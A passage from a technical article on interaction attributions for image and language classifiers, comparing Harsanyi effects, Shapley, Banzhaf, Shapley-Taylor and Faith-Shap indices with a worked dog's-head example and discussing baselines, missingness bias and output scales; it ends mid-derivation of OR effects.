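Whether the Shapley value undervalues an input depends on what the user wants to know. Masking the input worth 7 lowers the output by only 1, because another input supplies 6, while masking the input worth 4 lowers it by 3. The Shapley value correctly ranks these two inputs by how much the output drops when each is masked. Aggregated Positive Interactions better describes what an input could supply when its substitutes are absent.

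The filter also treats conflict like redundancy. In the earlier network where the eye and nose each gave 2 alone but 0 together, it gives each region a score of 2 even though they cancel each other. Chang and colleagues consider redundancy and saturation the more reasonable explanations of negative changes in a cooperative game, but they warn against removing these changes when a drop in the output is meaningful, as in regression.

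In the image experiments, they divided ImageNet photographs into 400 patches and estimated the scores with gradients. They then added patches to an empty picture, highest score first, until the class probabilities almost matched those for the whole photograph. This took an average of 203 patches with their filtered scores, 282 with a comparable estimate of the Shapley value, and 272 with KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator of that value. The filtered scores gave a more compact explanation, but it still covered about half the picture. KernelSHAP sometimes did better on a test of how much the highest-scoring patches raised the logit.

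### Measuring a group in different surroundings

The change Δ_{ij} f(T) extends from pairs to groups of any size. The discrete derivative of a group S in a context T of other visible regions is

Δ_S f(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |L|} f(T∪L)

The Harsanyi effect I(S) is the discrete derivative Δ_S f(T) with T = ∅, where everything outside the group stays masked. For a single region, the discrete derivative is the region's marginal contribution. In general, Δ_S f(T) is the sum of I(S∪T′) over all subsets T′ of T. The earlier comparison of 1.0 and 2.2 for the eye and nose illustrated this effect of visible surroundings.

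Several authors define a group's score as a weighted sum of its derivatives over all contexts. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) use a general form in which the weights depend only on the sizes of the group and the context. They note, citing the game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens, that every score with suitable versions of the linearity, symmetry and dummy properties has this form. These three properties do not determine the values of the weights.

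Grabisch and Roubens proposed two sets of weights. Their Shapley interaction index treats S as a single player, lets it arrive in random order among the other regions, and averages the derivative over the sets of regions that precede it:

I_Sh(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ_S f(T) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} I(S∪T) / (|T| + 1)

The right-hand side gives the index in terms of effects, a form that *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* also derives. The ear comes before the eye and nose in half of the orders, so the index for the eye and nose is (1.0 + 2.2)/2 = 1.6. This equals the pair's effect of 1.0 plus half of the triple's effect of 1.2.

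The Banzhaf interaction index gives all contexts equal weight, as if a coin toss decided whether each outside region is visible:

I_Bz(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Δ_S f(T) / 2^(n − |S|) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} I(S∪T) / 2^|T|

The pair of eye and nose again gets 1.6 because there is only one region outside it. The two indices differ for single regions. The Shapley interaction index of a single region is its Shapley value, whereas the Banzhaf index gives 1.3 for the eye, 1.8 for the nose and 0.6 for the ear, a total of 3.7.

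Both indices count a large group's effect again in the score of every smaller group inside it. The Shapley interaction indices of all single regions, pairs and the triple add up to 8.0, twice the output. Readers can compare these scores with each other but can't add them up to explain the output.

### Treating the group as one player

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, measure a group by how much it gains from always acting together. They fuse the regions of S into one player [S], compute its Shapley value, and subtract the Shapley values that the members would have without one another:

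B(S) = φ([S]) − Σ_{i ∈ S} φ(i)

For each φ(i), the other members of S stay masked throughout.

The fused eye and nose add 2.5 if they are unmasked before the ear and 4.0 − 0.3 = 3.7 if they are unmasked after it, so their joint value is the average, 3.1. The eye's value is 0.5 when the nose is always masked, and the nose's value is 1.0 when the eye is always masked. Subtracting these two values from the joint value gives 3.1 − (0.5 + 1.0) = 1.6, which equals the Shapley interaction index of the pair.

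For larger groups, B(S) differs from the Harsanyi effect because B(S) includes the interactions of all subgroups with two or more members. If the dog's head is part of a larger picture whose other regions have no influence, B(S) for the eye, nose and ear is 4.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.3 = 2.2. This is the sum of the pair's effect, 1.0, and the triple's Harsanyi effect, 1.2. B(S) alone doesn't show which subgroup is responsible for the score.

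Positive and negative interactions can also cancel in the total. Imagine three regions a, b and c, where the pair a, b has an effect of 2, the pair b, c has an effect of −2, and there are no others. Then B(S) is zero, as it would be if the regions did not interact at all. Zhang, Xie and colleagues therefore add a second measure. They consider every way Ω of dividing S into separate groups, fuse each group C, and take the difference between the highest and lowest totals:

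max_Ω Σ_{C ∈ Ω} φ([C]) − min_Ω Σ_{C ∈ Ω} φ([C])

In the example, fusing a with b gives the highest total, and fusing b with c gives the lowest. These totals differ by 4, the sum of the absolute values of the two effects.

The match is not always exact. If the pairs {a, b} and {b, c} each had an effect of 2 and {a, c} had an effect of −2, the absolute effects would sum to 6. But the measure would remain at 4, because every division that includes both positive pairs also includes the negative one.

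Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested whether their method finds the right divisions by applying it to three sets of 10,000 formulas with known structure. It grouped the variables of at least 99.9% of operations correctly. However, merging variables with positive pairwise interactions was correct for at least 99.6%, which left little room for the more elaborate method to do better. In film reviews, the groups it found in the language model BERT often matched phrases. The researchers considered only groups of consecutive words, so there were 512 ways to divide ten words. Image regions have no such order, and ten of them can be divided in 115,975 ways.

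Fusing regions into one player can also change their total Shapley value. The eye and nose have Shapley values of 1.4 and 1.9, a total of 3.3, but as one player they get 3.1. The triple's effect of 1.2 is now split between two players instead of three, so the pair receives half of it rather than two thirds. The Banzhaf value avoids this for pairs, and the fused eye and nose get 3.1, the sum of 1.3 and 1.8. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) examines this conflict for both Shapley and Banzhaf values and redefines a group's score so that any remaining difference comes only from the effects of groups that contain some, but not all, of the scored group's members.

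### Scores that stop at a chosen order

Scores for single regions and pairs are easier to inspect than scores for all 2^n groups. Two indices let the user set a maximum group size k and score only groups up to that size. The scores still sum to f(N) − f(∅).

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, leave the Harsanyi effects of all groups smaller than k unchanged. They then divide the effect of each group larger than k equally among its subgroups of size k:

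I_ST(S) = I(S) if |S| < k

I_ST(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} I(S∪T) / C(|T| + k, k) if |S| = k

With k = 2, the triple's 1.2 is split among its three pairs, 0.4 each. The eye-nose pair then gets 1.4, the other two pairs get 0.4 each, and the single regions keep 0.5, 1.0 and 0.3. The index is named after the Taylor series, which describes a function by its derivatives at one point and a remainder. Here the derivatives at the fully masked image give the scores for groups smaller than k, and the scores for groups of size k include the remainder. For k = 1, the index is the Shapley value.

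Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from approximation instead. They look for scores E(T), for groups of at most k regions, whose sums come as close as possible to the network's outputs on all masked images. The scores minimize

Σ_S μ(S) · [ f(S) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ k} E(T) ]²

The approximation must match the network's output exactly on the intact image and the fully masked image. For all other images, the weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)], so images with very few or very many visible regions count most. Tsai and colleagues prove that these are the only weights for which the approximation satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and efficiency. With k = 1, the solution is again the Shapley value, so the additive network in the earlier table is the best additive approximation to the dog's-head network under these weights.

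The solution also has a formula in terms of effects. With s = |S| and t = |T|, it is

E(S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · [s/(k+s)] · C(k, s) · Σ_{T ⊋ S, t > k} [ C(t−1, k) / C(t+k−1, k+s) ] · I(T)

In the dog's head example with k = 2, the triple is the only group with more than k regions. The formula adds half of the triple's effect to each pair and subtracts a sixth of it from each single region. The table compares the results.

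| Score | Eye | Nose | Ear | Eye, nose | Eye, ear | Nose, ear | All three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi effect | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.7 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 4.0 |
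| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 4.0 |

Faith-Shap's subtraction of 0.2 from each single region makes sense given its predictions, which are 0.2 too low for images with one visible region and 0.2 too high for images with two. Shapley-Taylor predicts the images with one visible region exactly but is 0.4 too high for those with two. Its total squared error is 0.48, twice Faith-Shap's 0.24. Shapley values alone have an error of 5.80, so adding pairs reduces the error far more here than choosing between these two indices.

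Three of the indices give the pairs in this example the same values only because it has so few regions. If a group of four regions has an effect of 1 and there are no other effects, each of its six pairs gets 1/3 from the Shapley interaction index, 1/4 from the Banzhaf index, 1/6 from Shapley-Taylor and 3/10 from Faith-Shap.

Tsai and colleagues also define a Faith-Banzhaf index, which weights all masked images equally and does not require an exact match for the fully masked and fully unmasked images. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) includes this index, so both the Shapley and Banzhaf families remain in use.

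### The dispute over which score to use

These disagreements arise only from effects above the chosen order. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through a two-input model in which Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order 2 return the Harsanyi effects. At order k, both do the same for any number of regions if no group larger than k has an effect. If a network relies on larger groups, choosing a score also means choosing where to assign their effects.

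Dhamdhere and colleagues object to the Shapley interaction index because it inflates interactions. For the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, they expect each variable to have a main effect of 1 and the three pairs to share c. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3, but the Shapley interaction index gives each c/2, for a total of 1.5c. The inflation grows with group size. For a product of n variables, the pair scores sum to n/2 although the output is 1.

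Subtracting half of each pair's score from its members' Shapley values restores the correct total. Fumagalli and colleagues describe a general version of this correction, known as n-Shapley values. In the three-variable function, the correction gives each variable a main effect of 1 − c/6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues give 1 − c/3, but the terms would then not sum to 3 + c.) When c is greater than 6, the main effect is negative, even though no variable ever lowers the output.

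With three variables, Faith-Shap of order 2 gives the same main effects, so the objection applies to it too. In the dog's head example, the ear's score would become negative if the triple's effect rose above 1.8. A reader might then conclude that the ear counts against "dog", even though showing it always raises the output. The negative score is one term of the best approximation and is misleading on its own.

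Tsai and colleagues direct their main criticism at Shapley-Taylor. They imagine eleven people working on a task that requires at least two. Each person contributes 1 and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, so the output for a group S is |S| − 0.1·C(|S|, 2) when it has two or more people and 0 otherwise. They consider scores of about 1 per person and −0.1 per pair the sensible description.

| Score | Each person | Each pair |
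|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, k = 2 | 1.08 | −0.113 |

Shapley-Taylor gives pairs the wrong sign. One person working alone produces nothing, so the index gives each person a score of 0, and the 55 pairs must account for the entire output of 5.5. For six people it predicts 1.5, while the true output is 4.5 and Faith-Shap predicts about 4.3. If the friction is 0.2 instead of 0.1, all eleven people together produce nothing and every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, although teams of two to ten people still produce something.

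This weakness matters for images. The lower orders of Shapley-Taylor share the Harsanyi effects' dependence on nearly empty pictures. Faith-Shap uses all the masked images, so a few odd outputs affect it less. But it predicts 0.95 for a person working alone, who actually produces nothing, so someone using it to check whether a single region is enough for the network would get the wrong answer.

Averaging over contexts can also cancel out opposite interactions. This happens with the majority function, whose output is 1 when at least two of three regions are visible and 0 otherwise. When the third region is masked, the output is 1 only if both of the others are visible, so their derivative is 1. When the third is visible, either of the others is enough, and the derivative is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero for every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues find zero implausible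 for a function that depends so heavily on combinations, and prefer the 1/3 that Shapley-Taylor gives each pair. Faith-Shap of order 2 also gives zero to each pair, and gives 1/3 to each region. The Harsanyi effects keep the two cases separate by giving 1 to each pair and −2 to the triple, though the −2 is not easy to interpret.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against signed pair scores, on the grounds that one number cannot show how much of an input's usefulness is unique, how much duplicates other inputs and how much depends on combination. In their test case, the label depends on whether the number of ones among three binary inputs is odd or even. Knowing two inputs does not help predict the label, while knowing all three reduces the expected squared error by 1/2. The Shapley interaction index still assigns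 1/4 to each pair. Aghilar and colleagues state that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the pairs zero and thereby erase the interaction. The pairs get zero only if the top order is 3 or more, and the interaction is then still recorded as a score of 1/2 for the triple. With a top order of 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/6 and Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/4.

Instead of an average, their alternative reports the largest positive and the largest negative derivative for each pair over all contexts. For the majority function, each pair scores 1 for synergy and 1 for redundancy, which describes both situations correctly. However, these scores no longer add up to the output, and they don't identify the context in which each extreme occurs.

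The full set of Harsanyi effects avoids the choice because it includes every order. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both equal it when k = n. It reproduces every output exactly and is enough to compute all the other scores. But with 20 regions it contains 1,048,576 effects, compared with 210 scores for single regions and pairs.

Exactness can also make a simple rule look complicated. The eleven-person task can be described in one sentence, but its Harsanyi effects are 1.9 for each pair, −3 for each triple, 4 for each group of four, and so on to −11 for all eleven. All 2,036 groups of two or more people have a nonzero effect. Without the exception for people working alone, each person would have an effect of 1, each pair −0.1, and every larger group zero.

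Fumagalli and colleagues call the choice of a single index an open question, and the examples suggest that the best choice depends on what the scores are for. Faith-Shap is the better short summary of how the output varies across masked images. Shapley-Taylor suits a reader who wants the lower-order scores to be actual effects and can accept top-order scores that also include effects of larger groups. A reader who wants to know whether a large group matters needs its Harsanyi effect, because a summary that stops at pairs spreads that effect over the group's members.

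## What counts as a region and as a missing region

Every score compared so far is calculated from the same list of outputs f(S). To produce that list, a researcher has to decide what counts as a region, what replaces it when it is masked, and which number to take from the network. Each decision can change the effects, sometimes enough to turn a positive effect negative.

### One product, three explanations

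Take the function f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), with baseline values b₁ and b₂. The output is 1 with both variables visible, b₂ with only x₁ visible, b₁ with only x₂ visible, and b₁b₂ with both masked. The pair's effect is therefore

1 − b₂ − b₁ + b₁b₂ = (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)

| Baseline (b₁, b₂) | Empty set | x₁ | x₂ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
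| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Each row sums to 1, the output at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the variables seem to work only together. With (0.5, 0.5), each also contributes alone. With (2, 0), the pair has a negative effect, because replacing x₁ with 2 raises the output from 1 to 2. All three rows correctly describe the same function, but each measures effects relative to a different baseline.

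As in the product, a group's effect generally depends on how far each of its variables lies from its baseline value. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) shows this by expanding the output in a Taylor series around the fully masked input. The group's effect is then a sum of terms, each containing a positive power of (x_i − b_i) for every variable i in the group. If a region already looks like its baseline, masking it changes nothing, so every group that contains it has an effect of zero. With a black baseline, for example, any group containing a dog's pure black nose would have zero effect, however much the network relied on the nose.

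### The usual stand-ins

The simplest baseline is zero, which is black in raw pixel values. Another is the mean value of each pixel over many images. A third option is to blur the region. Some researchers instead fill the region with content that plausibly goes with the visible regions, and average the network's output over many such fillings.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues criticize all of these methods. Black or gray patches can create new edges, blurring leaves coarse shapes and colors in place, and plausible fillings require estimating which contents occur together, which is difficult. To compare the methods, they masked random cells of an 8×8 grid in 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They added up the absolute effects in the masked images, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided the result by the total for the original images. A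 low ratio means masking removed most of the old effects and created few new ones.

| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Plausible fillings | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score single features, advises against a zero baseline for images and recommends a blurred or mean image instead. The results on the digits support this advice, but on CIFAR-10 zero has a lower ratio than either alternative. Twenty images per dataset are too few to settle which simple baseline is best, but the results suggest that it depends on the data.

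### Learning a baseline that makes effects sparser

The learned baseline in the table comes from an argument that wrong baseline values can create extra effects. Suppose a function is a single product of terms (x_j − δ_j). With the baseline values δ_j, only the whole group has an effect. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that m wrong baseline values can split this effect into as many as 2^m effects. For example, if three of five values are wrong, up to eight groups have effects: one pair, three triples, three groups of four and the full group of five.

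They conclude that the best baseline is the one that leaves the fewest salient effects. Searching for it directly would mean computing every effect repeatedly. They instead adjust the baseline by gradient descent, penalizing contributions that regions make when few others are visible, because wrong baseline values split a large group's effect among smaller groups. Starting from zero or from the mean led to similar baselines, except in a few dimensions.

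Ren, Li and colleagues use a related method that penalizes the sum of the absolute effects. They start each baseline value at the mean and let it move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. In a test on 20 samples of tabular data about TV news, the learned values gave fewer sizable effects than the means did. The match is exact with any baseline, so it can't be used to judge whether the learned values are better.

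### Does this beg the question?

If baselines are chosen to make the effects sparse, that sparsity is weak evidence that the network relies on only a few groups, because a search for baselines with few large effects will tend to find them. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the network, and say that how to define an optimal baseline is an open problem.

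The simplest account of a network may be the closest to its real logic, as Ren, Zhou and colleagues argue from Occam's razor, but it can also be empty. In the product example, the baseline (1, 1) equals the input, so masking changes nothing and only the constant 1 remains. Using the image itself as the baseline would likewise leave only a constant for any network. The narrow range that Ren, Li and colleagues allow around the mean usually prevents this, as does requiring many different images to share one baseline. These rules ensure that the baseline still represents absence, which sparsity does not do.

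A learned baseline can closely resemble the original image, which makes it a strange way to represent the absence of what the image shows. This happened in a test where Ren, Zhou and colleagues used adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead a network, as the starting baselines. For LeNet, a small network trained on digits, learning reduced the average distance to the original image from 2.33 to 0.43. They count this as a success because the learned baseline undid much of the attack.

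In tests on 100 artificial functions with known baseline values of 0 or 1, the method also recovered about 98% to 99% of the values. It recovered 87% to 92% on functions from an earlier study. The correct baseline value in these tests is the one that switches off a term of the formula, and it isn't always 0. For example, if a term is active only when x₃ = 0, the correct baseline for x₃ is 1. The tests show that the search usually finds the simple description when a function was built from one, but they can't show that a trained image network was built that way.

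The results in the table have a similar weakness, because the ratio measures how strong the effects remain, and the learned baseline was trained to weaken some of them. A learned baseline is still useful for making an explanation shorter. Sparsity is more convincing evidence that the network itself is simple when researchers fix the baseline without looking at the effects, or run the same search on an untrained network and compare the results.

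### Masking blocks inside the network

Recent studies of image networks often mask part of a feature map instead of the pixels. A feature map is a grid of vectors that an early layer calculates from the image. Each vector describes a small area of the image, with one number, or channel, for each kind of feature.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet, all standard image classifiers, using one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The procedure has four steps:

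1. Trim the edges of the feature map and divide the rest into a 5×5 grid. Each block then contains 22×22 vectors in VGG-16 and 10×10 in the ResNets.
2. Select the ten blocks with the highest average activation as the input variables.
3. To mask a block, replace every vector in it with the same fixed baseline vector. The other 15 blocks always remain visible.
4. Run the remaining layers and record the log odds of the correct class.

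The measured effects can include contributions from the always-visible blocks. In the dog's head example, keeping the ear visible raised the effect of the eye and nose from 1.0 to 2.2, because the pair's effect then included the effect of all three regions together. If the ear could never be masked, its own effect of 0.3 would also be included in the starting output f(∅), and a reader could not tell that the ear was involved.

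With 15 permanent blocks, each reported effect of a group is likewise the sum of 2^15, or 32,768, effects from the full game with 25 blocks. These reported effects explain how the output changes as the ten chosen blocks are added to the rest of the picture, but not how the network gets from an empty picture to its answer.

High activation doesn't guarantee that a block matters for the class. A block of brightly patterned carpet could be among the ten while a dog's plain flank always stays visible. Because the choice of blocks depends on the image, the variables in one image don't correspond to those in another.

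Masking a feature map also leaves the earlier layers out of the explanation, since they process the intact image every time. In VGG-16, each vector at the chosen layer depends on a 14×14-pixel area, and neighboring vectors are only two pixels apart. Pixels near the edge of a masked block therefore still influence vectors in the next block, so masking a region removes most, but not all, of what the network has calculated about it.

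Other studies make different choices. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* divides the feature map into an 8×8 grid, draws ten random patches from the central 6×6, and replaces masked features with zero. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) uses the same settings. The ten patches cover 16% of the grid, compared with 40% in the 2026 procedure. There is some justification for using zero here, because these layers end with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The network therefore often produces zeros at this point, though probably not in every channel across an entire patch.

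In a different analysis, Zhang and colleagues covered the whole 5×5 grid by joining neighboring blocks into 12 pairs and leaving one block single. This gives 13 variables and 8,192 masked images, whereas 25 separate blocks would require more than 33 million. Every block in the grid is masked in some images, but the variables are coarser.

### Masked images unlike any training image

A photograph with half its area painted black resembles almost nothing in an ordinary training set. Sarpong and Commey describe a network's output on such an image as extrapolation. The alternating sum can't separate the network's response to the missing content from its response to the oddness of the picture.

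*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from brain scans. A network correctly detected a tumor in an intact scan. When the researchers blacked out patches unrelated to the tumor and left the tumor visible, the network predicted "healthy". Across many scans, masking pushed predictions toward "healthy" even when the researchers did not mask the central patches, where tumors were most likely to be.

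This kind of systematic shift is called missingness bias. Researchers measure it by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and intact images. The measure is imperfect because hiding a real tumor should make "healthy" predictions more frequent, and because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The scan with the visible tumor is clearer evidence, since masking other parts of the image should not have changed the network's prediction.

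A small calculation shows what such a bias does to group effects. Suppose the log odds of "dog" drop by 1 whenever at least two of the three head regions are masked, simply because the picture looks odd. The fully masked image and the three images with one visible region all lose 1, while the others stay the same. The alternating sum then adds 1 to each pair's effect and subtracts 2 from the triple's:

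| Group | Effect without bias | Effect with bias |
|---|---|---|
| eye, nose | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| eye, ear | 0 | 1.0 |
| nose, ear | 0 | 1.0 |
| eye, nose, ear | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Two pairs that had no effect now appear to have one, and the triple's effect has changed sign. If each masked region instead lowered the output by a fixed amount, the distortion would be smaller, because it would add that amount to each individual region's effect and leave the effects of larger groups unchanged.

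*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that baselines that produced more natural images also removed less information. It tested 11 baselines on a ResNet and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It measured how much each baseline lowered the logits, as a sign of removed information, and how far the masked image lay from the nearest training image in the network's feature space. In most cases, the networks still confidently predicted a class when the baseline filled the entire image, so a baseline that looks blank to a person may still carry information for the network.

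Picard and colleagues studied tests of single-region scores, including the common Insertion test, which starts from an empty image and adds regions in order of importance. On average, 80% of the Insertion score came from images unlike the training data. The effects of small groups are also computed from nearly empty images, so they are susceptible to the same problem.

Filling the gaps with realistic generated content can leave the evidence in place. In one example, a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow behind it, and a generative model asked to fill in the masked snow paints more snow. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that brings the activations just before the network's last layer close to zero. This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the other baselines, but it looks very different from one network to the next. Comparing two networks then means either giving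 them different baselines or using one that may suit neither.

In response to the general worry about unnatural images, Ren, Zhou and colleagues argue that an image can look unnatural to people without creating abnormal features in the network. They also found that white noise triggered far fewer salient effects than ordinary images. This is a fair warning against judging baselines by eye, but Picard and colleagues measured strangeness by the network's own features and still found a problem with the usual baselines.

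Sridhar and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained a linear correction of its logits, so that predictions on masked inputs would better match those on intact ones. This often reduced missingness bias as much as retraining the network or changing its design, although retraining did best on the brain scans. They therefore regard the bias as largely superficial. Replacing masked patches with the average color gave inconsistent results.

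Their test covered medical data, and they caution that the bias may be harder to correct in other kinds of models. The correction also works best with a separate version for each share of masked patches, but a group effect is an alternating sum over images with different numbers of masked regions, so the corrections themselves would contribute to the effect. After correction or retraining, the effects describe the modified network, which may not be the one in use.

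The 2026 procedure avoids the most extreme images by keeping at least 60% of the grid visible in every one, but this leads to the mixing of effects described above. It is hard to get both a cleaner separation of groups and more natural images.

A network's owner could exploit the difference between masked and ordinary images to hide what the network does. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on two explanation methods, KernelSHAP and LIME, in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that the methods create. Harsanyi effects have no obvious protection against such an attack, since they are computed from 2^n images, all but one of which are masked.

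### Merging and splitting regions

The choice of regions matters as much as the choice of baseline. If we merge the dog's eye and nose into one region, leaving only the ear separate, we can no longer distinguish the effects of the eye, the nose and the eye-nose pair. The merged region's effect is their sum, 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.5. Likewise, the eye-ear pair, the nose-ear pair and the triple become one pair with an effect of 0 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.2. In general, a merged group's effect is the sum of the effects of all the original groups it combines.

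Merging regions can hide how they combine, which group effects are meant to reveal. In the earlier examples with an eye and a nose, one network added their contributions, another needed both, and a third needed only one of them. Once the two regions are merged, each network has a single effect of 4.

The order of an effect therefore depends on the grid as well as on the network. If a network responds only to a whole eye and the grid cuts the eye in half, the response is a pair effect. If a coarser grid puts the whole eye in one region, the same response is a single-region effect. Findings about low-order and high-order effects can be compared across studies only if the studies use similar regions.

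Merging regions also changes single-region scores. Merging the eye and nose lowers their total Shapley value from 3.3 to 3.1, because they then receive half of the triple's effect instead of two thirds. The table compares these totals with a third score, proposed in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*.

| Score for eye and nose | Eye and nose separately | Pair | Share of the triple's 1.2 | Total |
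|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Shapley value after merging | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Proposed coalition score | – | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The two Shapley totals differ whenever a group with a nonzero effect contains at least two of the merged regions and at least one other region, unless the differences from several such groups cancel.

The proposed score for a coalition S counts only groups T that contain all of S, and gives S a share in proportion to its size:

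φ(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (|S| / |T|) · I(T)

The 1.8 figure leaves out the 1.5 that the eye and nose contribute separately. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* attributes the conflict between coalition and member scores to groups that include only part of the coalition. Such groups cause the gap between 3.3 and 1.8, but the gap between 3.3 and 3.1 comes from a group that includes the whole coalition.

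The new score is useful for finding how much of the output depends on having the eye and nose together. It is less useful for predicting the effect of covering both, which lowers the output by 3.7 because their separate effects disappear too. Subtracting the output with both covered from the output with both visible gives that effect more simply than any of the three scores.

There is no standard way to divide an image into regions. A regular grid needs no human judgment, but it cuts through objects. Hand-drawn parts make effects easier to interpret and images easier to compare, since every face has the same parts. However, the choice of parts also determines which patterns can be found. For example, Zhang and colleagues used nine facial parts to study a network that detects eyeglasses. None of the parts is the glasses, and a frame usually crosses both eyes and the nose, so a network that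 responds to the frame as one object could appear to combine three facial parts.

### Logits, log odds or probabilities

The output scale can create or remove group effects even when the regions and baseline stay the same. The next table converts the log odds for the dog's head into probabilities and recalculates the effects.

| Group | Effect in log odds | Effect in probability |
|---|---|---|
| eye | 0.5 | 0.122 |
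| nose | 1.0 | 0.231 |
| ear | 0.3 | 0.074 |
| eye, nose | 1.0 | 0.071 |
| eye, ear | 0 | −0.007 |
| nose, ear | 0 | −0.020 |
| eye, nose, ear | 1.2 | 0.010 |

The triple has the largest effect in log odds, almost a third of the total, but accounts for only about 2% in probabilities. The eye and nose already bring the probability of "dog" to 0.92 without the ear, which leaves little room for a further rise. In probabilities, the pairs that include the ear also have small negative effects.

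The masked images rank in the same order from least to most doglike on both scales, but the gaps between their scores change, and the effects are calculated from those gaps.

Switching from logits to log odds can create an effect as well, because log odds also depend on the rival classes:

log odds of dog = z_dog − log Σ_{k ≠ dog} e^(z_k)

In a hypothetical classifier with the classes dog, cat and fox, the dog logit is always 0. Showing the eye lowers the cat logit from 4 to 0, and showing the nose does the same to the fox logit. No logit contains a pair effect, since each depends on at most one region. Yet the log odds of "dog" are −4.69 with both regions masked, −4.02 with either one visible, and −0.69 with both visible. The pair's effect on the log odds is −0.69 + 4.02 + 4.02 − 4.69, or about 2.65.

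The network's decision does require both regions, because "dog" remains unlikely as long as either rival has a high logit. But this effect arises from competition between classes, so we shouldn't infer that the network has a detector for an eye together with a nose. A logit is better for studying how the regions affect one class's raw score, while log odds are better for studying how they affect that class's score relative to its rivals.

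Two explanations may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the network. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both use the same output and equally fine regions, then comparing their baselines and approximation errors. They treat the disagreement as substantive only if all of these match.

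## Redundant regions and OR effects

Even with the regions, baseline and output fixed, a simple rule can produce many effects when regions can substitute for one another. Suppose a network needs to see only one eye to recognize a face. Its output is 0 when both eyes are masked and 1 otherwise.

Each region has an effect of 1, and the pair has an effect of −1 that corrects for the overlap. The effects have the same signs as in the earlier network, where either the eye or the nose was enough.

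With more interchangeable regions, the corrections need corrections of their own. Let the output be 1 whenever at least one of m regions is visible. In the alternating sum for a group S, the signs of all subsets cancel, but the empty set has an output of 0 and drops out. What remains is

I(S) = −(−1)^{|S|}

which is +1 for groups with an odd number of regions and −1 for groups with an even number. If a network recognizes sky from any one of ten blue patches, there are 1,023 nonzero effects, 512 of them positive and 511 negative.

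Since all these effects are equally strong, no threshold can separate important groups from unimportant ones. Dropping the larger groups doesn't work either. The true output for the intact picture is 1, but the effects of the single regions and pairs add up to 10 − 45 = −35, and adding the triples changes this to 85.

### Effects that any region can trigger

Li and Zhang (2023) introduce a second kind of effect, the OR effect, for such cases in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*. An OR effect counts when at least one region of its group is visible, whereas the Harsanyi effect is an AND effect. Their example is a review that calls a movie "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to signal a negative opinion.

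If OR effects alone are to reproduce the output on every masked image, they must satisfy

f(T) = f(∅) + Σ_{S ∩ T ≠ ∅} I_or(S)

for every set T of visible regions. Li and Zhang prove that only one formula does this:

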